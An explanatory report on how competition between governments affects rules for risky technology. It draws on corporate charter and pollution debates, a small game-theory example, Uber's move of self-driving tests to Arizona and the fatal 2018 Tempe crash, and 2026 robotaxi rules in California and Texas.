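# Competition Between Governments to Host Risky AI Testing and Deployment

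## When competition for investment weakens rules, and when it does not

In regulatory competition, governments set their rules partly to attract or keep companies that could operate elsewhere. It has a long history in taxation, company law and pollution control. In artificial intelligence (AI), it concerns where companies test driverless cars, build data centers, and train, evaluate and release AI models. Governments compete by offering lighter rules, faster permits and subsidies. Lighter rules helped Arizona win Uber's self-driving tests from California.

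Economists and legal scholars have disagreed since the 1950s about how such competition affects rules. Some expect a race to the bottom, in which every government ends up with weaker rules than it would choose if the others did not weaken theirs. Others expect a race to the top, in which standards rise because companies or their customers value good rules. The dispute matters for AI because risky work in one country may cause harm in others. A frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, can be tested in one country and reach users in many others on the same day.

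### What a host gains and what it risks

Jobs and tax revenue are the obvious gains from hosting technology companies. *AI regulation*, a 2025 article by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold on strategic behavior by governments and technology companies, uses Ireland as its example. Ireland presented itself as the low-tax, low-regulation place to do business inside the European Union (EU). Technology companies settled there, hired local people at high salaries and raised Irish exports, and each arrival gave the government more reason to cater to the industry. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched the incentives. A government that hosts new technology may also gain expertise, since local engineers and officials learn how it works before anyone else does, and its residents may get early access to a driverless taxi or an experimental drug.

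The host must weigh these benefits against injuries to its own people, the cost of any subsidy, and its growing dependence on companies that can threaten to leave again. Hosted activities may also harm people outside the host's territory, which is called a spillover. In the Irish case, Lancieri and colleagues argue that other EU countries bore the harm while Ireland kept the jobs. A government in that position has little reason of its own to tighten its rules.

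### From town beaches to company charters

The theory starts with Tiebout (1956), *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, a paper about where people choose to live. Economists in the early 1950s had concluded that no market could determine how much a government should spend on public goods, because rational voters understate what they want, hoping to enjoy the parks while others pay the tax. Tiebout argued that this holds for a national government but need not hold for towns. If many towns offer different combinations of services and taxes, people can move to the one that suits them, and their choice reveals what they want, much as a purchase does. A family with children might choose a town that spends on schools, while someone else chooses one with a municipal golf course.

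The result depends on assumptions that Tiebout stated explicitly. Residents must be able to move freely, know all the differences between towns, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends so that they need not live near a job. No town's services may help or harm its neighbors. Each town also has a best size, set by a fixed resource such as the length of its beach, and seeks newcomers only while it is below that size. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, put the theory in rigorous form and found that it held only under very special assumptions, which make the public goods essentially private. Under more general assumptions, a stable outcome may not exist, or it may be possible to improve on it for some people without making anyone worse off.

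A state trying to attract a test program also differs from Tiebout's towns in who moves. People who move between the towns live with the result of their choice. With a test program, the company moves and the residents stay, so the company's choice of location shows what it wants but very little about what pedestrians want.

Scholars have argued over how US states compete for incorporations. A firm can incorporate in any state, wherever it has its offices, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and its shareholders. Delaware dominates this market. William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, attacked the arrangement in 1974, as Loewenstein (2000) recounts in *Delaware as Demon*. Of 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in January 1973, 606 had incorporated in Delaware, and corporation services brought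 in roughly a quarter of the state's revenue. Managers decide where to incorporate, so Cary reasoned that Delaware's legislature and courts favored them over shareholders and would adjust the law again if another state offered managers better terms. He wanted federal minimum standards to stop this race between states.

Ralph Winter, then a law professor, replied in 1977 that the same competition protects shareholders. In Loewenstein's account, investors who dislike a state's law pay less for shares of companies incorporated there. This raises those companies' cost of capital and lowers their earnings and share prices, until an outsider can cheaply buy control of one and reincorporate it under better law. Managers who foresee this will choose a law that investors like, so a state that wants their fees will have to offer it.

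Half a century of evidence has not settled the debate between Cary and Winter. *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* (Kahan, 2023) finds the extreme form of each position untenable, because managers have not taken all the shareholders' wealth but do sometimes choose rules that protect themselves. Studies of share prices generally find a rise of around 1 percent when a company announces that it will reincorporate in another state. This seems to support Winter, but shareholders must approve such a move, so the rise may show only that managers cannot push through a bad one. It also leaves out companies that stayed put because staying suited their managers. *Explaining Delaware's Dominance* (Eldar and Magnolfi, 2025) adds that companies with more institutional ownership (shares held by pension funds, mutual funds and similar investors) tend to choose Delaware when they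 go public, which fits a demand for shareholder protection better than it fits Cary's account.

It is unclear whether states compete for corporate charters. Loewenstein doubted it, and Kahan argues that only Delaware makes a serious effort. Most other states would earn little from attracting charters under their existing taxes, and most would have to amend their constitutions, over the objections of trial lawyers, to copy Delaware's specialized business court. Nevada is a partial exception. It raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100 in 2003, offers extremely lax law to firms that want it, and attracts about 6 to 7 percent of companies that incorporate outside their home state. Nevada has filled this niche for years, while Delaware, whose main attraction is its courts, has remained dominant.

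CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Charter Competition* (2017) takes a bleaker view. It argues that the contest can produce only deregulation, rather than a race to the top or the bottom, because no electorate, in Delaware or elsewhere, can impose meaningful rules on corporations without first ending the competition. This claim is too strong if most states are not competing, but voters do lose much of their say in a state that companies can leave at no cost.

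Delaware's competition for corporate charters is a poorer guide to risky technology than its fame suggests. A company can change where it is chartered without moving its operations. As Loewenstein points out, companies decide where to operate based on labor, taxes and markets, and company law hardly affects the choice. Shareholders, the possible victims of weak company law, are also unusually well placed to protect themselves because they can pay less for the stock and vote on a move, while a pedestrian near a test car can do neither.

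### Dirty factories and clean cars

Pollution is a closer comparison, because a factory harms people who never dealt with its owner. In 1992 the legal scholar Richard Revesz's *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* disputed the usual argument for national environmental standards in the United States, which was that states would otherwise lower their own standards to attract industry. Revesz argued that a state that relaxes its standards gains jobs and taxes but gives its own residents dirtier air, so a government that weighs one against the other has no reason to set standards too low. He added that federal standards would not end the competition, since states could still compete through taxes or looser rules on worker safety. Revesz did accept federal action against pollution that crosses state lines, because the state that hosts the polluter gains the benefits while people elsewhere breathe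 the dirtier air.

This argument is strong as long as the host fully counts the harm to its residents. A governor who can announce new jobs this year may discount illnesses that a successor will have to deal with.

Strict standards can also spread. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car emissions. Carmakers would not give up such a large market, so they built cars that met its limits. Once they had paid for the engineering, they had less to fear from the same limits elsewhere, and other American states adopted them. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, later described a similar global process, which she named the Brussels effect.

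Lancieri and colleagues summarize Bradford's conditions for a strict rule to spread beyond the jurisdiction that adopts it. The jurisdiction must have a large market and the capacity to regulate, the rule must govern something that cannot easily move elsewhere, and the company must prefer making one version of its product to making two. In their example, after the EU required a common charging port, Apple put USB-C on its new iPhones worldwide from the iPhone 15 onward, although it could have kept its own connector outside Europe. A single worldwide design was possible because no other government insisted on the old connector.

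### Rules on the place and rules on the market

Revesz wrote mainly about rules on factories, while Vogel and Bradford wrote mainly about rules on products, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. A place-of-activity rule, such as a limit on a factory's smoke or a permit to test a car on public roads, binds only what people do inside the territory, so a company can escape it by moving the activity. A market-access rule binds anyone who sells or offers a product in the territory, wherever the company made or tested it, so moving production or testing elsewhere does not avoid the rule.

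Google Books shows why this distinction matters. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defense in American copyright law. European copyright law applies only to copying done inside Europe, so the scanning created no liability there, even though Europeans could use the finished service. This is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company places an activity where the rules suit it and keeps the benefits of other markets. Lancieri and colleagues see the same opportunity in AI, because it is uncertain whether EU copyright law covers training a model outside the EU, even though the EU's AI Act applies to providers wherever they are.

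Their article presents these moves as a game. A government first decides whether to regulate, and normally starts with conduct inside its own borders, which is easiest to police. The company then complies, evades by moving the activity while still hoping to serve the same customers, or leaves the market. If it evades, the government either tolerates it or extends its rules to conduct abroad. The game can end with no regulation, compliance, some companies complying while others evade, or withdrawal from the market.

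How easily a company can evade a government's rules depends largely on what it sells. Customs officers can stop a car at a port, but an online gambling site is hard to block. Even so, Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies can foresee how the government would respond. For example, a US federal appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centers. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires US-based companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever it is stored.

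Extending a law's reach can work well, but governments do not always do it because other governments can do the same. A company then faces conflicting obligations that it cannot escape by moving, so it has to build regional versions and loses the savings of a single global product. At some point it may prefer to leave a market, as Google and Meta left China.

When several governments set rules at the same time, companies can also share the profits of evasion with a lax host through wages and taxes, which gives it a reason to stay lax. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes: different local regimes that tolerate one another, international harmonization, the spread of one strict market's rules, and fragmentation. For AI they expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because they argue that governments now treat AI as a matter of national power and will not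 let a foreign regulator set their rules. In an article for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold interpret the US executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several earlier AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move operations to the United States.

Smuha (2021) gave an earlier and more hopeful account in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, written before the EU had proposed its AI law. Smuha argued that countries racing to develop AI would also race to regulate it, because the first mover gains an advantage. Suppose country A adopts strict rules and its own companies adapt to them. Companies in country B that export to A must also comply, so they bear a cost that their purely domestic rivals avoid. These exporters lobby B's government to impose similar rules on everyone, and B adopts a standard that A's companies already meet.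 The model for this reasoning was the EU's data protection law, which many countries imitated.

Lobbying is the step most likely to fail in Smuha's mechanism, because an exporter in B may find it cheaper to press A to loosen its rules or to withhold its product from A. Lancieri and colleagues report both. Companies have used the fear of falling behind to push for changes to European privacy and AI rules, and Apple and Meta withheld new AI models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. The mechanism therefore requires that exporters be unwilling to lose A's market and not expect to negotiate weaker rules.

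Smuha is more cautious about whether competition will produce good rules through trial and error, as in Tiebout's model of competing towns. The literature lists five conditions for a race to the top. Governments must be free to set their own rules, information about those rules must be open, governments must be able to change course quickly, companies must be able to switch jurisdictions cheaply, and there must be no significant spillovers. Smuha found the first condition met for AI and the rest doubtful. Moving staff, capital and computing infrastructure is expensive, and a state may feel no pressure to regulate a system that causes harm only abroad, such as one for meddling in foreign elections.

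A common global rule also has risks. It may be only as strict as the most reluctant state will accept, and if it is flawed, the flaw affects every state and there is no alternative in use to compare it with. Smuha favors a mix of cooperation and competition, with common rules especially where harm crosses borders.

### Ten units of activity

To combine these arguments in a small example, suppose two states share 10 units of a risky activity, such as test programs, and each unit is worth 1 to the state that hosts it. The expected harm per unit is 0.8 under light rules and 0.2 under strict rules. If both states choose the same rules, each hosts 5 units. If only one state has light rules, activity moves toward it. Each state's payoff is its gain from hosting minus the harm to its own people.

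| Situation | Both strict | One light, one strict | Both light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays with the host; a lone light state attracts all 10 units | 4 each | light 2, strict 0 | 1 each |
| Both states share the harm equally; a lone light state attracts all 10 units | 4 each | light 6, strict −4 | 1 each |
| Both states share the harm equally; a lone light state attracts 6 units | 4 each | light 3.2, strict 1.2 | 1 each |

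When each state bears all the harm from the activity it hosts, two states with strict rules earn 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 4 each. If one loosens its rules, it attracts all the activity but also all the harm, and earns only 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2. Strict rules can therefore last without a treaty, which is roughly Revesz's point. But two states with light rules earn 1 each, and neither will tighten alone because it would lose all its activity and earn 0. They can therefore stay lax even though both would gain by tightening together.

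Now suppose the two states share all harm equally. A state that alone adopts light rules hosts 10 units and suffers half of the total harm of 8, so it earns 10 − 4 = 6, more than the 4 it would earn if both kept strict rules. Its strict neighbor hosts nothing, suffers the other half of the harm and earns −4. Each state does better with light rules whatever the other does, so both adopt them and earn 1 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the race to the bottom in its pure form. The same result can occur without an equal split. If a share *s* of the harm stays with the host, a state that alone switches to light rules earns 10 − 8*s*, which exceeds 4 when *s* is below 0.75. Each state therefore gains by abandoning strict rules if more than a quarter of the harm falls on its neighbor.

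In the last row, the harm is still shared but the activity is less mobile, so a lone light state attracts 6 units and the strict state keeps 4. Total harm is 6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.6, or 2.8 for each state. The light state therefore gets 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, less than the 4 it would get if both states were strict. A state facing a light neighbor also does better strict (1.2) than light (1), so each state does better with strict rules whatever the other does. To gain by loosening its rules while the other stays strict, a state would have to attract a little more than 7 units.

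The example treats each state as a single actor that carefully weighs gains and losses, and it leaves out politics within the state. It still shows that "race to the bottom" describes only one of several possible sets of payoffs, and that fairly small changes in the facts move two governments from one set to another.

### Four questions for any contest

Whether competition weakens rules depends partly on whether the activity can move. In the example, the difference between 10 units and 6 decides the outcome when harm is shared. A company can truck test cars to another state. A data center cannot move once it is built, but its owner can choose freely where to build it, so a government's bargaining position may be weakest before construction and much stronger afterward.

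A government with light rules also attracts less testing if companies must satisfy a strict regulator elsewhere to sell in the main markets. Testing under light rules then saves them less, so fewer units move. In the example, market-access rules push the number that move down from 10 toward 6. These rules do less to protect people near the test site, who may be hurt long before a company applies to sell its product.

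Whether competition weakens rules depends partly on who bears the harm. A host that would suffer the harm itself has reason to be cautious, provided that its officials take that harm into account. If the harm falls on other states, or on people with no voice in the host's politics, the host can gain from a deal that does more harm than good overall.

The last question, whether anyone can check what the company did, can change the answers to the other three. In the case where harm stays at home, officials who believe that light rules cause harm of 0.2 per unit, when the true figure is 0.8, expect to earn 8 by adopting light rules alone. They go ahead and earn 2. Any estimate below 0.6 is enough to make this look worthwhile. Strict rules have a similar weakness when they rely on self-certification, in which officials accept a company's own declaration that it meets a standard without first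 testing the product. If the declarations are false and the true harm is still 0.8, two states with strict laws earn 1 each, the same as if both had light ones.

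## Uber moves its self-driving tests from California to Arizona

California required companies to get a permit before testing self-driving cars on public roads, but Arizona did not. In December 2016, just after California took the ride-hailing company Uber's test cars off the road, Arizona's governor used this difference to recruit Uber. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix.

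### A $150 permit

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed Executive Order 2015-09 on August 25, 2015. According to the Department of Energy's summary, *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, the order directed state agencies to support testing on public roads and created a committee to advise the state's transport department. An authorized person with a US driver's license had to monitor and operate each vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, examined the order in its inquiry into the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), notes that the person directing the vehicle could be inside or outside it, and that the order did not direct the transport department to require applications.

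California had adopted its testing rules in 2014, and Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted them. A company needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and proof that it could pay $5 million in damages. The permit cost $150 for up to 10 cars and 20 drivers. The company had to test its cars under controlled conditions first, and on public roads a trained test driver had to sit in the driver's seat, either driving or "actively monitoring" the car. The company vouched for its own drivers and decided for itself that its cars were safe enough for public roads.

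In mid-December 2016 Uber began running self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state's permit for testing autonomous vehicles. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excluded driver-assistance systems that need constant human control or monitoring, and Uber argued that this exempted its cars because an operator had to sit behind the wheel. *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016) reported that twenty other companies already held the permit. A video then showed one of Uber's Volvos rolling through a red light. Uber blamed the human driver, but two months later it emerged that the automated system had been at fault.

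The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars on December 21, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. Its director also offered to speed up an application for the permit, according to KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*. Uber loaded the cars onto trucks the next morning. Ducey had been inviting the company on Twitter since the previous day, and he said in a written statement, "California may not want you, but we do." The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised the state as an ideal place to test, partly because there were "no special permits or licensing required."

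Uber was already testing in Arizona before its dispute with California, so this was not a simple case of a company leaving a strict state for a lax one. Emails that the governor's office released in 2018 show that testing began in August 2016, four months before the dispute, according to CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor*. Ducey's spokesman denied that there had been any secret testing. Uber also soon returned to California, which had not weakened its rules to get the company back. In March 2017 Uber accepted the permit it had refused, and the DMV approved two cars and 48 backup drivers, as the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported.

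However, most of the growth took place in Arizona. Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* summarizes company documents obtained by the New York Times. The documents describe the Phoenix area as Uber's main testing ground, with 400 employees and more than 150 cars, and attribute this to a "favorable regulatory environment" and favorable weather. The dispute with California therefore probably expanded and sped up a move that Uber had already begun.

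### The crash in Tempe

The NTSB's figures for the Tempe center alone are smaller, at 40 cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. In September and October Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, after installing a tablet that made recording easier. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to put more cars on the road. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees had raised safety concerns about the change.

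On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber car in autonomous mode was approaching at 45 miles per hour. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her first as a vehicle and then switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other." Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

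The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay in which the operator could take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash entirely. With about 0.2 seconds left, braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

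The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and tested 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

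The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and had done so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research on pilots, air traffic controllers and others who supervise automation shows that people are bad at watching for rare failures, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not taken this problem seriously enough.

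Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their few checks caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing."

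### The March 2018 order

Ducey had issued new rules, Executive Order 2018-04, on March 1, less than three weeks before the crash. Reporters disagreed on whether they were strict. Phoenix New Times' *New Rules* said the order ended Arizona's time as the Wild West of self-driving tests, while Randazzo (2018), in *Gov. Ducey*, saw it as an effort to remain the most permissive state. Both had a point, because the order explicitly stated that a car could drive with nobody inside and set new conditions only for such cars.

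A company testing an empty car had to declare in writing to the transport department that the car met federal safety standards or was exempt from them. It also had to declare that the car could bring itself to a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, if the automated system failed, and that the car met the requirements for registration, licensing and insurance. The declaration was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the department had no process for checking whether it was true.

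Uber never had to file one, because its cars always had an operator inside. A company with a person in the car only had to obey the laws for ordinary traffic. The order treated the operator as a sufficient safeguard and did not require the company to explain how it would keep the operator's attention on the road.

### Would California's rules have prevented it?

California's most relevant rule required test drivers to actively monitor the car. If the operator had done so, Herzberg would probably have lived. But Uber already banned phone use, and an Arizona statute already banned drivers from watching video. A third rule would have achieved little without enforcement, and none of the California permit conditions that the NTSB lists involved checking on drivers at work.

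The other provisions were even less relevant. California did not require a second operator. It required training, but the operator had completed a three-week course, and the NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors. The insurance requirement helped pay for harm only after it had happened, and the rule on prior testing let the company judge whether its cars were ready.

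Uber had held a California permit for a year when the crash happened. California had approved Uber even though it had no safety plan, so it is hard to argue that the same review in Arizona would have stopped the company.

The best argument for California's approach is that companies had to report each year how often a human driver took over or the system gave up control. Lee (2018) compared the figures after the crash. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, averaged 5,600 miles between such events in California, and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise averaged 1,250. Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles in Arizona, little more than one lap of the 11.2-mile Tempe route. Arizona did not require companies to disclose these numbers, so its officials could underestimate the danger they were accepting on behalf of residents.

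Even so, better reporting might not have changed much. The figures are a crude measure, since a company can improve them by making its software keep control for longer, which may be more dangerous. Arizona also had some warning without them, because in March 2017 the news site Recode obtained internal documents showing how often Uber's drivers had to take over. Morris found that Arizona's officials took no action. California's regulators had acted against Uber within about a week of its launch in San Francisco, which suggests the two states differed as much in their willingness to intervene as in their written rules.

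Pennsylvania came closest to a rule that addressed the failure in Tempe. Its July 2018 guidance asks companies testing above 25 miles per hour to put a second operator in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training. A second person might well have noticed the television show. But Pennsylvania wrote the guidance after the crash, partly in response to it, and had none like it when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before March 2018.

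Much of what went wrong was under Uber's control, regardless of what the state required. Uber chose to use one operator per car, to disable Volvo's brakes without fully replacing them, and to leave most of the camera recordings unwatched. It reversed all three choices before it resumed testing nine months after the crash. In Uber's simulation, a September 2018 version of its software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian and braked in time.

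The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, had none for automated driving either. It also did not require emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard by switching it off. NHTSA invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California.

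Arizona's light rules therefore explain why so many of Uber's cars were in Tempe better than they explain why one of them hit a pedestrian. The NTSB's finding of insufficient oversight is still fair, because a state that asked how Uber would deal with inattentive operators might have exposed the weakness before anyone died. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators and have a group of experts evaluate it before granting a permit, which would go further than California's 2014 rules. The NTSB also acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules make testing safer.

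### Did light rules attract testing?

States believed they were competing. In 2011, at Google's request, Nevada became the first state to legalize road tests of autonomous vehicles. Hawaii offered companies personal attention rather than lighter rules. The Governor of Hawaii's *EO 17-07* (2017) made a senior official in the governor's office their point of contact. By spring 2018, according to Brookings' *The state of self-driving car laws across the U.S*, 22 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on autonomous vehicles, and ten more governors had issued executive orders.

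It is less clear that this activity moved much testing. In the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun in self-driving car industry*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith said in 2015 that it was "not clear passing a law has led to greater testing anywhere," because existing law often allowed the tests already. But the official in charge of Nevada's program said in the same article that regulation was the main reason the truckmaker Daimler had come, after problems in Europe. Smith saw Nevada's law partly as a stepping stone, since California, where Google had its headquarters, quickly passed its own.

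Smith expressed doubt about new laws before Uber's move. Arizona attracted Uber with an executive order and a promise to leave companies alone, which is compatible with his view.

The Brookings analysis comes closer to showing that testing moved. Twenty companies logged more than a million autonomous miles in California within two years, but growth slowed after September 2016 as more states passed laws to attract testing. The timing is consistent with companies moving tests to other states, but it does not establish that they did. California's figures do not show whether companies drove more miles elsewhere, and Arizona did not require companies to report their miles.

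Arizona's officials did see more interest from companies. Ducey's chief of staff told Fronteras Desk, in *Gov. Ducey Sets New Rules Of The Road For Autonomous Vehicles*, that only one or two companies had been very active in 2015, but many had asked about testing in the past year. Waymo, Cruise and Intel were all testing around Phoenix by then. But the whole industry was growing, and the number of companies with California permits also rose, from 20 in December 2016 to 62 by January 2019.

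Permits are an imperfect measure, because a company can hold one and do most of its testing elsewhere, as Uber did. Still, they show that California's rules did not drive the industry out. Companies also had other reasons to choose a location. The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* reports that Pittsburgh's mayor thought companies wanted clear rules and officials who already understood the technology. The city had years of experience with vehicles from Carnegie Mellon University.

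There is little sign that the competition pulled California's rules down to Arizona's level. In April 2018 California began allowing tests with no driver in the car, which Arizona already permitted. Brookings suggests the stable rate of human takeovers may have prompted the change, though pressure from neighboring states could have played a part. California still required a separate permit with stricter conditions, including continuous remote monitoring, and by January 2019 it had granted only one.

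### What the crash cost

Uber stopped testing in every city the day after the crash. On March 26 Ducey suspended its tests in Arizona. In a letter quoted in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor* (Korosec, 2018), he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. Uber then let its California permit expire, and in May it closed the Arizona program for good. It had hoped to launch a self-driving car service in Arizona by December.

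Instead, Uber restarted its tests in Pittsburgh that December, on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two operators in each car. Pennsylvania had given it a permit under guidance that Uber's crash had helped to shape.

Arizona lost Uber as an employer but kept the rest of the self-driving industry. The death occurred in the state that had sought the tests, which in Revesz's theory should give a government reason to be more careful. Ducey punished the company but did not change the rules. In November 2019, according to the NTSB, any other developer could still test in Arizona as Uber had. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the March 2018 order into state law. The lower house approved the bill 59 to 0, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of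 Arizona* still describes the state as home to much of the world's testing and commercial deployment.

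## Robotaxis and driverless trucks in Texas and California

After the Tempe crash, competition over self-driving vehicles shifted from tests to paid services. By 2026 robotaxis, taxis with no human driver, carried passengers in both California and Texas, with Waymo and the carmaker Tesla as the main operators. California examines a company's evidence before letting it remove the driver, while Texas accepts the company's own assurance.

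A company can test robotaxis in Texas and use what it learns anywhere, but it has to operate in San Francisco to sell rides there. California's testing permits are therefore place-of-activity rules, which a company can avoid by testing in another state. Its permits for paid rides are market-access rules, which a company has to meet to serve customers in California.

### An examined permit and a signed statement

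A company that wants to run robotaxis in California needs three permits from the DMV, first to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, and finally to deploy commercially. The DMV tightened these steps on April 28, 2026, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must now drive 50,000 miles at each of the two testing stages and submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

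*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains the review. The safety case must address at least 14 areas, and DMV officials evaluate its substance, with help from outside experts if needed. Before granting a deployment permit, they must give public notice and find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk," which the rules don't define. A company that later makes any of seven listed changes, such as running its cars on different days, must get its permit modified, which requires more mileage and documents. A company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers for money.

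Texas did not require a permit for driverless vehicles until 2026. A 2017 law let automated vehicles drive with nobody inside if they could obey traffic law, met federal standards, and had a recording device, registration and insurance. It also barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules. In 2025 the legislature passed *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires companies to get authorization from the Texas DMV before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The requirement became enforceable on May 28, 2026.

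To get the authorization, the company must sign a statement that its vehicles meet six conditions listed in the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Five repeat the 2017 law. The new one requires a vehicle to be able to stop safely if its automated system fails. The company must also certify that it has given the state's public safety department a plan for how police, firefighters and ambulance crews should deal with its vehicles. By law, officials must approve any complete application. The authorization is free and does not expire.

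This is self-certification, much like the declaration Arizona introduced in 2018 for empty cars. Texas added a penalty, making it a crime to operate without an authorization, with each day counted as a separate offense. But the law requires no test miles or evidence, and it does not apply while a human driver is in the vehicle, so Uber's arrangement in Tempe would have needed no authorization.

One of the six conditions is compliance with federal law, but manufacturers also certify their own compliance with federal vehicle standards, and those standards still do not cover automated driving. So a company can truthfully sign that part of the Texas statement without having shown anyone that its software drives safely.

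### How each state can stop a fleet

California's DMV can revoke a permit if it finds that a company's vehicles pose an unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard. Since April 2026 it can also limit a fleet's size, or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it operates, which gives officials options short of a ban. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Local emergency officials can electronically order vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

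In Texas, the DMV may act against a dangerous vehicle only if its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The DMV must first send the company its evidence and allow a reasonable period to correct the problem. If the company fixes the problem and certifies the fix, it keeps its authorization. Otherwise the DMV issues a decision, which the company has 10 days to challenge. A suspension takes effect only once the decision is final, and the company can then ask for a hearing. If the hearing is not held within 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

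Under Texas law, the department can act on safety problems only through this process, even after a car has injured someone. But it can immediately suspend a company that fails to update its documents.

The Texas DMV also warns that it is unlikely to act on complaints that do not involve serious injury, which excludes much of what has bothered residents. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) describes dozens of complaints in Austin about Waymo cars stalling, speeding and crashing, and others about cars illegally passing school buses. A video showed one temporarily blocking an ambulance on its way to a shooting. Police can still ticket the company, but the city cannot impose rules. California's new rules address such problems more directly by requiring companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and to report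 vehicles that get stuck.

### Counting miles and cars

California kept its test programs despite competition from Texas. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the state DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reported 4.5 million for the previous year, but the total had also exceeded 9 million the year before that. Annual test mileage can evidently halve and then double without any general change in the state's appeal.

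The figure covers only tests on California's public roads. It excludes tests in other states, on private land and in simulation, and all driving under a deployment permit. When a company moves from testing to paid service, its miles drop out of the count even as it puts more cars on the road. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week across the United States in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, Waymo alone drives as many miles as California's annual test total in less than three weeks.

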